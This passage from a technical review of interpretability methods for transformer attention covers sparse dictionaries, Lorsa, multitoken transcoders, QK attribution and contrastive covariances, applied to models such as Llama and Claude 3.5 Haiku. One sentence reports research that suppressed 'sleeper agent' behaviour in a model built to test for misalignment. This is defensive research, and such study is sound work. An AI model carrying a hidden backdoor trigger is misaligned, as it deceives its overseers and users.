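Jermyn and colleagues added the two normalised errors and divided the sum by $\sqrt{2}$, which may also favour the joint SAE. If a normalised error is the squared error as a share of the total variance, the combined error of two layers with equal variance is the average, so the divisor should be 2. Two errors of 0.4 would then give 0.4, but dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.57. This 0.17 difference is more than half of the joint SAE's reported advantage of about 0.3 at equal L0. Under this definition, the true saving in active features would be smaller than the reported half.

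### Low-rank outputs and unused features

Sparse dictionaries trained on attention outputs often contain many features that never activate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link this to the outputs varying strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others.

They measure this with the effective rank. From the activations of many tokens, one computes the singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is

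$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and two in the ratio 3 to 1 give about 1.75.

In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs have 4,096 dimensions but an effective rank of only about 2,520. Wang and colleagues report that effective rank is typically around 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. But the residual stream sometimes has the lower effective rank, as in the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, where it was 990, compared with 1,122 for the attention output.

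The output matrix $W_O$ contributes to the low rank by shrinking some directions of the concatenated head outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest head superposition as an intuitive explanation, because heads that share features would write into overlapping subspaces. Their finding that each head on its own uses close to its full number of dimensions fits this idea. However, heads that duplicate one another would also produce this overlap.

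SAEs trained on lower-rank activations tend to have more unused features. In SAEs with 32,768 features and 64 active at a time, 55% of the features for the attention output of layer 15 never activated over 10 million tokens, compared with 8% for the residual stream. In layer 7, the figures were 76% and 0.06%.

Random initialisation may partly explain why some features go unused. The 768 directions with the most variation make up 19% of the 4,096 dimensions, so a random feature direction has on average only 19% of its squared length among them. Most of such a feature's initial output lies in directions where the data vary less, which adds error. Training may then suppress the feature before it becomes useful. Wang and colleagues have not established the mechanism, and they describe the link between low rank and unused features as a correlation.

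Their remedy is to project all the initial writing directions onto the 768 directions with the most variation and use the same vectors as reading directions. The alternative is an established auxiliary loss that trains the SAE to use inactive features. The table gives results for layer 15 with 32,768 features, 50 active at a time.

| Training method | Unused features | Normalised error | Increase in model loss |
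|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Random initialisation with auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Projected initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The projection brings more than 16,000 additional features into use but reduces the error by only 5%, and the auxiliary loss achieves much of the same benefit. With a million features, Wang and colleagues reduced the unused share from 87% to below 1% by combining the projection with an optimiser that updates a feature's parameters only when the feature is active. The projection alone left more features unused than the auxiliary loss did. It also had little effect when training started with many active features and gradually reduced their number.

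A layer's output can have low effective rank with or without superposition. If a layer writes 10,000 features, it has to pack them more tightly into 2,500 dimensions than into 4,096. But a layer that writes only 2,500 features in perpendicular directions could have the same effective rank and no superposition. The number of features in an SAE cannot distinguish these cases, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary and an SAE can split one feature into several.

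Effective rank also gives little weight to rare features. A feature with strength 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 if it is on at half of all tokens, but only 0.01 if it is on at 1 in 10,000. A direction with little variation may therefore contain rare features. In layer 15, the strongest 39% of directions recover more than 99% of the loss, but the average loss also gives little weight to rare events. Wang and colleagues found almost no SAE features that point mainly along the weakest directions. They note that these directions may contain no separate features, or that their signals may be too small for an SAE to learn.

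Low rank makes it less likely that the layer's combined output is short of dimensions, because if it were, we would expect the features to spread more evenly over the available directions. Individual heads could still be short of dimensions, since each has only 128 in this model and uses nearly all of them.

### Why the head attended there

The tracing formula holds the attention weights $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ fixed. An output SAE can therefore show that a head copied "Which" from a particular position, but not why the head attended to that position. Changing the source token might also change the attention weights, so the traced contributions don't predict what the model would do with different text.

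This is a serious limitation when the computation consists entirely of choosing a position. Jermyn and colleagues point out that in a multiple-choice question, the interesting logic is in which answer the model attends to. Their output SAEs found interpretable features, but these were often easy to guess from what the MLP layers were doing. The heads behind a feature can also vary from one text to another. Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multitoken transcoders, which assign each feature a fixed combination of heads, although these also take the attention patterns from the original model. Explaining those patterns requires decomposing the queries and keys.

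## Testing head superposition with replacement attention layers

*Gated Attention Blocks* separated behaviours that shared heads in toy models by training a larger attention layer to imitate the original. Three other designs apply the same idea to trained language models. They use many simple units, each of which should do little. Researchers can then measure how many of the original heads contribute to each unit.

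### A wide layer of simple heads

In their informal notes, Jermyn and colleagues describe a replacement layer with many ordinary heads, each of which should hold one attentional feature. Besides the squared error, training minimised a penalty on the complexity of each head. After trying many penalties, they settled on the form

$$\big[\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

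where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Keeping this sum small tends to keep the rank low.

The exponent $\beta$ has to lie between these limits so that the penalty favors splitting unrelated skip-trigrams into separate heads but keeping an induction head as a single head. Suppose a layer implements $n$ unrelated skip-trigrams, and each needs one singular value of 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. A single head for all of them has a nuclear norm of $n$ in each circuit and a penalty of $n^{2\beta}$. Separate heads have a total penalty of $n$, which is smaller if $\beta > \tfrac12$. An induction head compares tokens along $N$ directions and copies content along $M$ directions, and any match may have to trigger any copy. One head has a penalty of $(NM)^\beta$, which is smaller than the total penalty of $NM$ for rank-one heads covering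 every combination if $\beta < 1$.

Some heads in the replacement layer implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blame the training setup. They found it hard to scale to large numbers of heads, had many loss functions and settings to choose from, and lacked a clear measure for comparing these options. They still think the approach could work, though not easily. They turned to simpler experiments that each address part of the problem.

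### Multitoken transcoders

A multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model and learns only how to combine them. It first computes the strength $e_{jm}$ of each feature $m$ at each source position $j$ from the residual stream, with an encoder like an SAE's. It then moves the feature to later positions with a weighted sum of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes the result in the direction $d_m$:

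$$z_{im} = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \ell_{mh}\, a^{(h)}_{ij} \Big) e_{jm}, \qquad \hat o_i = \sum_m z_{im}\, d_m.$$

The numbers $\ell_{mh}$ form the feature's head loading vector, which is the same for every text and can have negative entries. An additional pattern, in which every position attends only to itself, lets a feature act without moving information between positions. The toy model that compresses five attention behaviours into two heads mixes patterns in the same way.

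Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s, or the point where a repeating pattern in code first breaks. Many others attend positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it, and the researchers don't know why.

To test for head superposition, Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. On inspection, its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated or that didn't fit the feature's usual pattern. The researchers describe this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

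Another comparison suggests that where a feature moves and what it contains are linked. The researchers trained an encoder as an ordinary SAE, with no information about attention, and then learned only how to move its features through single heads. This method did no better than single-head transcoders, and sometimes much worse, except at very low L0, where the error was high. Its features were also harder to interpret.

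### Lorsa

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns its own attention patterns. Each of its units, which He and colleagues call Lorsa heads, reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction. If $A^{(u)}_{ij}$ are the attention weights of unit $u$, its activation at position $i$ is

$$z^{(u)}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(u)}_{ij}\,(w^{(u)}_V \cdot x_j).$$

At each position, Lorsa keeps only the $K$ units with the largest activations, multiplies each activation by the unit's output direction, and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error between this sum and the original layer's output. He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, with text from a pool of 800 million tokens for each.

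| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token ($K$) | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters relative to the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

Ideally, a unit's QK circuit would also have only one dimension. But performance dropped severely when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so He and colleagues kept the full width. To save parameters, they made groups of 64 units share a QK circuit in Pythia, and groups of 128 in Llama. The 6,000 units in a Pythia layer can therefore form only 96 sets of attention weights at any query position. They note that each group closely resembles an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on each dimension of its output.

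Lorsa recovers many known behaviours in narrower form. In Pythia, separate units perform induction for the token "you", for last names, for abbreviations and for Italian text. Other units predict the next number in a sequence, suppress repeated names, or attend to the first token as a sink. In Llama, six units fetch the two numbers in "36+62=". Three of these fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Other Llama units attend from all later tokens in a sentence to topic words, such as those about the presidency.

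To compare the interpretability of Lorsa units and SAE features, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe each unit or feature from the texts that activate it most, and then to predict its behaviour on other texts. They did this for activations and for attention contributions in each of Pythia's 12 layers, with 100 units or features per group. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Its reconstruction error is larger than an SAE's, but an SAE has an easier task because it receives the output it has to reconstruct. Lorsa's advantage is that each unit has a single QK circuit, which can be examined to find out why the unit attended to a position.

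Both methods left most of their units inactive. Wang and colleagues linked unused SAE features to low-rank attention outputs. To address the inactive units, they propose initializing each group of Lorsa units in the active subspace of one original head.

OpenMOSS, He and colleagues' group, now combines Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP layers, so that both kinds of layer have sparse replacements. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers these replacements for Qwen3-1.7B on its page *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. According to its *Qwen3-1.7B* page, OpenMOSS released them in April 2026. This extends the method to another model, but it isn't an independent replication because the same group did the work.

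### How much content one behaviour moves

A skip-trigram only has to move one direction, whereas induction can copy almost anything, so attentional features might fall into two classes, with many small ones and a few large ones. Each transcoder feature writes only one direction, so a behaviour that moves many directions should appear as a cluster of features that share an attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues looked for such clusters by grouping transcoder features with similar head loading vectors. Induction features clustered strongly, often with nearly identical loadings. Features that track the position in a sentence and features that probably predict delimiters also clustered strongly.

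Cluster sizes followed a power law, with no gap between small and large clusters, and this held as the number of clusters requested varied over many orders of magnitude. An SAE trained on the values of two layers gave much the same result. Jermyn and colleagues infer that attentional features vary continuously in the number of dimensions they move.

However, cluster size is an indirect measure of dimension. Unrelated behaviours that rely on the same head have similar loadings and can be clustered together. The number of features per behaviour may also depend on how often the behaviour occurs in the training text, as well as on how many directions it moves. The result is evidence against two sharply separated classes, but the exact distribution could partly reflect the method.

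*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, that shows where some of the variety comes from. In a poem, the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. This head's flexibility is all in the QK circuit, whereas Lorsa must divide induction according to what is copied, because its outputs are one-dimensional. Luger and colleagues warn that both Lorsa and multitoken transcoders split such a behaviour into many units when a single high-rank unit might describe it better. They speculate that most attentional features may need only 2 to 6 dimensions,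 but that some may need nearly the full width of a head.

### Heads on broad data and on narrow tests

HeadVis is an interactive tool that shows what a head attends to across a wide range of text. Its case studies show that narrow tests can mislead. Earlier work had found a head in Haiku 3.5 that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broader data, this head also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, separated the three behaviours in the head's queries, keys and outputs. The description of the year behaviour was still incomplete, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, even though the tokeniser splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way.

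Another head seemed to select the answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions, but in this case the broader data didn't reveal unrelated functions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, the head also attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. The features that mark this content are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general behaviour, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test.

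Narrow tests of a third head gave a clear result, but it explained only part of the head's broader behaviour. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's matrices produce this effect by reversing the similarity between a country and its own cities. After subtracting averages, their mean cosine is 0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 between the head's queries and keys. For cities elsewhere, the mean in the head is 0.01. The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text, partly because an earlier head can write information about a place into an unrelated token. In a passage about Zambia, for example, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a", where an earlier head had written Zambian features.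 When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention on "a" fell to 0.08.

A head can do several unrelated jobs without superposition, because it can write along many directions and later layers can distinguish the jobs from its output alone. A neuron can't, because it writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head is in superposition. They suspect that some attentional features span several heads, but say there is "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn, who also worked on HeadVis, had expressed in the earlier notes growing confidence in superposition across heads and layers.

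### Does spread across heads mean superposition?

The single-head comparison is weaker evidence than its factor of two to four suggests. A mixture of heads includes using only one head as a special case, so if both versions train equally well, the mixture can't do worse. The single-head version may also be harder to train, because a feature that settles on the wrong head early may have difficulty switching.

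Redundancy alone could produce the whole factor. Suppose two heads perform the same job and write in the same direction $d$, but their attention weights differ somewhat from text to text. The layer's output is then

$$\sum_{j \le i} \left(a^{(1)}_{ij} + a^{(2)}_{ij}\right) e_j\, d.$$

A multitoken transcoder can represent this exactly with one feature that has a loading of 1 for each head. A transcoder restricted to single heads needs two features, both active whenever $e_j$ is positive, and with four such heads it needs four features. The restriction therefore makes L0 two to four times higher, even without any superposition.

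Trained models do contain such heads. The Lorsa unit for induction on "you" draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 in layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and He and colleagues found that both are induction heads. Models may also need fewer heads than they use. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains existing models further to make their attention sparse. It reports that, on a copying task, the sparse versions of GPT-2 and another language model, OLMo, needed substantially fewer heads to account for 90% of the behaviour. This suggests that the task didn't require as many heads as the original models used, although the additional training may have changed how the models perform it.

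Lorsa's statistics have the same ambiguity. He et al. counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit's output in Pythia-160M. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. (The main text says that about 25% of units span several heads, but the appendix it cites gives half.) The threshold is strict, since a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as spread over two. The count also doesn't distinguish heads that duplicate one another from heads that combine different patterns. It would be even harder to interpret with Wang et al.'s initialisation, because every unit would start out inside a single head.

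Two of Lorsa's design tests bear on the question more directly. In one, He and colleagues fixed the QK circuits at those of the original heads, so every unit had to attend exactly as one original head does. The layer then left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.2% when the circuits were trainable. The restriction resembles that of the single-head transcoder, but the increase in error was fairly small. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lorsa's test fixes the number of active units and measures the error, while the transcoder comparison fixes the error and counts the active units. The trainable circuits could also learn entirely new patterns, not just mixtures of the old ones.

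In the other test, they varied the number of separate QK circuits. Performance fell significantly when there were fewer circuits than original heads, but a suitable larger number preserved it. If a layer contained many more attention patterns than heads, we would expect a sparse replacement to keep improving as circuits were added well beyond the number of original heads. The test is therefore weak evidence against extensive superposition, at least of the kind in which each behaviour needs its own pattern.

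*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) avoids borrowed attention patterns by decomposing the model's own weights. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into a total of 38,912 rank-one pieces. Only about 10,000 of these remain in use, and about 205 matter at any one position. Training requires that the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Two pieces that merely cancel each other therefore both count as important.

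In this model's attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads. But a piece of the query matrix covers the queries of all six heads, and the training objective doesn't favour keeping it within one. The guarantee about removing pieces is also limited, because the decomposition withstood about 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of pieces to remove, but not 160. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the scalability and interpretation of such methods as still under evaluation.

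A better baseline would account for duplicate heads. Researchers could group heads that attend to nearly the same positions, then restrict each transcoder feature to one group while letting it mix the heads within that group. If this version performed as well as the unrestricted transcoder, duplicate heads would explain the original gap. If a large gap remained, features would be combining heads that attend to different positions. Researchers could also run this comparison on small layers with known behaviours, some with duplicate heads and some with more behaviours than heads, to measure the gap each case produces.

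A remaining gap could still come from heads that cooperate exactly, as in the two-head solution for skip-trigrams. To rule this out, researchers could check the original layer for the errors that the five-into-two toy model predicts. They could select features that use overlapping sets of heads, then compare texts where only one of these features is active with texts where several are.

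## Decomposing attention scores into pairs of features

Multitoken transcoders and output dictionaries take a head's attention weights as given. To explain those weights, researchers have to decompose the scores they are computed from. A score is a sum over pairs of features, but calculating that sum for a trained model requires either a list of the model's features or some other way to divide the query-key space.

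### QK attribution

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, take the features from SAEs that they train on the residual stream of every layer. At the query position $i$ and the key position $j$, the SAE gives

$$x_i = b + \sum_p f_p u_p + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = b + \sum_r g_r u_r + \varepsilon_j,$$

where the $u_p$ are now learned directions, $b$ is a constant offset (the bias), and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. Substituting both into $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ and multiplying out gives one term for each pairing of a query-side component with a key-side component. Because the bias and the errors have their own terms, the sum equals the score exactly. The researchers then rank the terms by size and look up what the features in the largest terms respond to. This breakdown of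 a score is its QK attribution.

With 100 active features on each side, there are 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, so ranking them is informative only if a few dominate. A term with the bias on the key side is the same for every key position, apart from differences in normalisation, so softmax removes it. A term with the bias on the query side shows which keys get higher scores regardless of what the query contains.

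To decide which heads to examine, the researchers measure how much each head contributes to a later feature. If feature $s$ at position $j$ influences feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$f_s f_t\; a^{(h)}_{ij}\; u_t^\top W^{(h)}_{OV}\, u_s.$$

With an SAE at every layer, each influence passes through only one attention layer. If influences spanned several layers, the number of possible chains of heads would grow exponentially. But influences through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt at hand.

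### Matches found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier work had shown that the model copies the name from the first "Sally", but not why it attends there. The attributions suggest that the relevant heads attend to names in general and also specifically to the names of aunts and uncles.

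To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input to the keys of selected heads. The values stayed the same, so these heads would still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The researchers had to remove the features in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, perhaps because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect.

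Another group of heads must first attend from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt", which adds the information that "Sally" names an aunt to that token. Their scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key. The analysis leaves out position, although in a text with several titles the heads would need to attend to the nearest one.

A second prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Here two matches add up, and the cross terms are weak.

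| Query feature | Key feature: "token after Mary" | Key feature: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

A head that compared only one direction in the query with one direction in the key could not produce this table. Each entry would be a query number times a key number, so the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the two off-diagonal entries. If both diagonal entries were 4, the off-diagonal entries would have to multiply to 16 and could not both be close to zero. The interaction therefore has a rank of at least 2. Other terms also contribute, including one from the query bias, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in any context.

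In a multiple-choice example, the model must choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The heads that select "B" respond to a "correct answer" feature in the key. Part of their score comes from the query bias, so they favour correct answers in general, and another part comes from a query feature that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". Kamath and colleagues checked the mechanism by suppressing "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into A or C. They couldn't explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because the SAE's errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

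In prompts such as "The color of a banana is yellow?", one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. In the first group, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score, and the pair of "red" and "banana" features lowers it. In the second group, the effects are reversed. Suppressing one "yellow" feature and injecting one "red" feature into the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

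The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A query feature for numbers five apart matches the key feature for "5", so the model can recognise a correct sum without calculating it first.

The attributions also help explain how the model finds opposites. For a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), the query contains "opposite" features and the key contains "adjective" features. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model suggest synonyms such as "faible" (weak).

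In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues also divide attention into contributions from features and use this decomposition to change a model's behaviour. They report that the intervention completely suppressed "sleeper agent" behaviour in a model built to test for misalignment.

### Why explaining one score is not enough

A QK attribution explains a single score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. Suppose a head gives options A and C a score of 6 and option B a score of 9. A feature shared by all three options contributes 6 to each score, and a "correct answer" feature contributes the other 3 to B's. The shared feature contributes the most to B's score but doesn't distinguish B from A and C. The "correct answer" feature raises B's share of the attention among the three options from 33% to 91%.

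One remedy is to decompose the difference between two scores, since any term that is the same at both positions then cancels. With more than two positions, the average score is a natural baseline if one weights it by attention, because for small changes

$$d \log a_{ij} = d s_{ij} - \sum_m a_{im}\, d s_{im}.$$

Kamath and colleagues can calculate both positive and negative terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that keep attention away from competing positions. They have to inspect these by hand.

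Individual attributions may also fail to reveal the rule that connects them. The head in Haiku that attends between the two tokens of a year had attributions to pairs such as "current token is 776" in the query and "current token is 1" in the key. These pairs did not reveal the cut-off at 1986, which Luger and colleagues discovered only by trying different years in the same prompt.

### A bilinear dictionary with a sparse mask

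A general-purpose SAE must represent everything in the residual stream, including information that a given attention layer ignores. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) therefore train dictionaries to reproduce attention weights. Reconstructing the queries and keys would waste capacity, because much of their variation affects only scores that are already so low that softmax makes them nearly zero.

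The method uses two dictionaries trained on the residual stream, one to produce the queries of all heads in a layer and one to produce the keys. The main loss measures how far the resulting attention weights differ from the original ones. Two further losses combine the new queries with the original keys, and the new keys with the original queries. These prevent the dictionaries from rotating queries and keys together, which would preserve every score but produce vectors that no longer match the originals.

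The product of the two dictionaries' output directions gives a score for every combination of query feature, key feature and head. The pairs with the largest scores aren't necessarily the important ones, for two reasons. The scores are calculated as if every feature had a strength of 1, although some features may usually be much weaker or stronger. They also don't account for whether the two features ever occur in the same text in the right order, and if they never do, their overlap is harmless.

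To find the pairs that matter in practice, Wynroe and Sharkey multiply each entry by a trainable mask value and train the mask to reproduce the attention weights with as few remaining entries as possible. In GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 features per dictionary and 12 heads, this reduced about 69 million entries to between 25,000 and 51,000. The masked version still reproduced attention patterns accurately, with minor discrepancies.

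Most of this reduction comes from features that never activate after training.

| Layer | Active query features | Active key features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

Inactive features alone account for about 98% to 99% of the entries. The mask removes 80–90% of the pairs of active features. The small number of active features could mean that attention layers need little of the information in the residual stream, but Wynroe and Sharkey think it also partly reflects imperfect training. Each layer uses more query features than the 64 dimensions of any one head, but fewer than the 768 query dimensions of all its heads combined.

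Some of the surviving pairs are easy to understand. One matches a month in the query with a number in the key that could be the day. Another has a query feature that is active on a large share of tokens and a key feature that is active only on the first token. This pair could make several heads use their attention sink. In layer 10, several query features attend to the same "name" feature, and the heads respond to these query features to different degrees. That might explain why the model has so many heads that copy names, since each could specialise in a different context. But many features and pairs were hard to interpret, and the method has been tried on only three layers of one small model.

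### QK diagonalization

Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter format that they call QK diagonalization. Each query feature may interact with only one key feature, its counterpart with the same number:

$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_m \phi_m(q_i)\, \psi_m(k_j),$$

where $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$ are the strengths of the $m$-th query and key features. Training compares the softmax of these scores with the original attention weights and penalises active features. In the simplest version, each strength is a single number, so each pair is one-dimensional.

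Decomposing an attention score into pairs of features is useful only if there are far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. The score is already a sum of $d_k$ products, one for each coordinate of the query and key, so a decomposition into $d_k$ active pairs would not simplify it. Jermyn and colleagues found it hard to reach a normalised error of 0.25 with far fewer than $d_k$ active pairs.

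About a thousand features that perform induction accounted for nearly all of the attention scores, regardless of dictionary size. The other features were almost never active in experiments on a single head. In experiments on several heads at once, they were active, but half raised the scores and half lowered them, so they tended to cancel out. The induction features were often interpretable. Some performed induction on surnames, on words for directions, or on syllables in words that start with C or K.

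The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs may be unable to reproduce attention patterns, though they don't rule out a training problem. They have since moved to larger features, in which $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$ are vectors and each pair contributes its dot product to the score.

This seems to conflict with Wynroe and Sharkey's result, but their format is more flexible. It can pair one "name" key feature with several query features, while diagonalization needs either a separate copy of the key feature for each pair or a single query feature that covers all the contexts. Their decomposition may also be less sparse than it looks. With 14 to 20 active features on each side, there are 196 to 400 active pairs before masking. If masking keeps 10–20% of them, each score is a sum of roughly 20 to 80 terms, compared with the head's 64 dimensions. The two projects also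 measured accuracy differently. Wynroe and Sharkey emphasise how little the model's loss rises when they substitute their attention weights, but they note that removing a layer's attention pattern does fairly limited damage.

### Contrastive covariances

Lee and colleagues, whose paper appears in the ICML 2026 conference listings, avoid dictionaries by comparing keys that match a query in one chosen respect with keys that don't. Their derivation uses the toy task in which a head has to find the position that shares two hidden variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with the query. Leaving out noise, the query and a key are

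$$q = Q_1 z_1 + Q_2 z_2, \qquad k = K_1 z_1' + K_2 z_2',$$

where the matrices combine the embedding of each variable with the head's query or key matrix. To isolate $z_1$, one takes a key $k^+$ with the same value of $z_1$ as the query, and a key $k^-$ with a different value, $z_1^-$. Both keys have the same randomly chosen $z_2$. The contrastive covariance is the difference between two averages over many such examples:

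$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

The products that mix $z_1$ with $z_2$ average to zero because the variables are independent and have mean zero. The products that involve only $z_2$ are the same in both averages and cancel. What remains is

$$\Delta C = Q_1 \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 z_1^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 (z_1^-)^\top\big] \Big) K_1^\top.$$

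If $z_1$ consists of $r$ random signs and $z_1^-$ is equally likely to take any other value, the expression in brackets is the identity matrix times $2^r/(2^r-1)$. $\Delta C$ then has rank $r$, provided the head preserves all $r$ dimensions of $z_1$. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of $\Delta C$ gives the matching subspaces for queries and keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99% of the total for all singular values.

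In the toy task, the method recovered the correct ranks whenever the head had room for both variables, but failed when they were in superposition. When the head had room for both, swapping two keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved all the attention from one position to the other. Swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had less effect.

These interventions are necessary because $\Delta C$ shows what information the queries and keys share, not whether the head uses it. Suppose the query represents a variable along its first coordinate and the key represents the same variable along its second. $\Delta C$ then has rank 1, but the match adds nothing to the dot product. The average effect on the dot product is the trace of $\Delta C$, which is zero here.

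Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They first studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a mixed list. In Llama, each of five categories had rank 1. Exchanging coordinates in the combined five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention to items of another category, so the heads also use other information.

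The rank of 1 may follow largely from the design. Within one category, the query varies little from item to item. If it didn't vary at all, $\Delta C$ would be the average query times the difference between two average keys, and such a product always has rank 1.

The results for objects in boxes are more informative. With nine boxes, the method could have found up to eight dimensions for their order, but it usually found two or three. The subspace for object identity usually had nine or ten dimensions, a number that levelled off as the researchers included more objects. Swapping coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping them in both moved most of it.

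The main limitation is that researchers must know which feature they are looking for before they can construct the matching and non-matching keys. The method also doesn't determine what counts as one feature. The toy head treated coordinates separately when it had enough capacity, so the three-dimensional feature the researchers defined could equally be three one-dimensional features.

### Singular vectors of the QK circuit

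Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, need neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. They apply an SVD to the QK circuit itself:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d_k} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Here the $u_k$ are mutually perpendicular directions for reading the query position, and the $v_k$ are the corresponding directions for the key position. In GPT-2 Small, this divides each score into 64 terms. (The researchers extend the matrix slightly to include the biases that this model adds to queries and keys.)

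They separate signal from noise by discarding the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 9, 5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −2, the last six add up to −0.5 and count as noise. The remaining two add up to 14, close to the full score of 13.5.

On the sentences about "Mary and John", the rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. This alone isn't strong evidence of sparsity, because the rule keeps few terms even when the contributions are random. It would keep about four or five of 64 random terms whose sum is one standard deviation above zero. Stronger evidence is that a head tends to use the same directions across many prompts, and that the number of directions fits the head's function. Head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, relies mainly on one direction. Head 6 in layer 8, which helps the model avoid the repeated name, consistently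 uses about six. Head 0 in layer 3, which detects repeated tokens, uses many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens.

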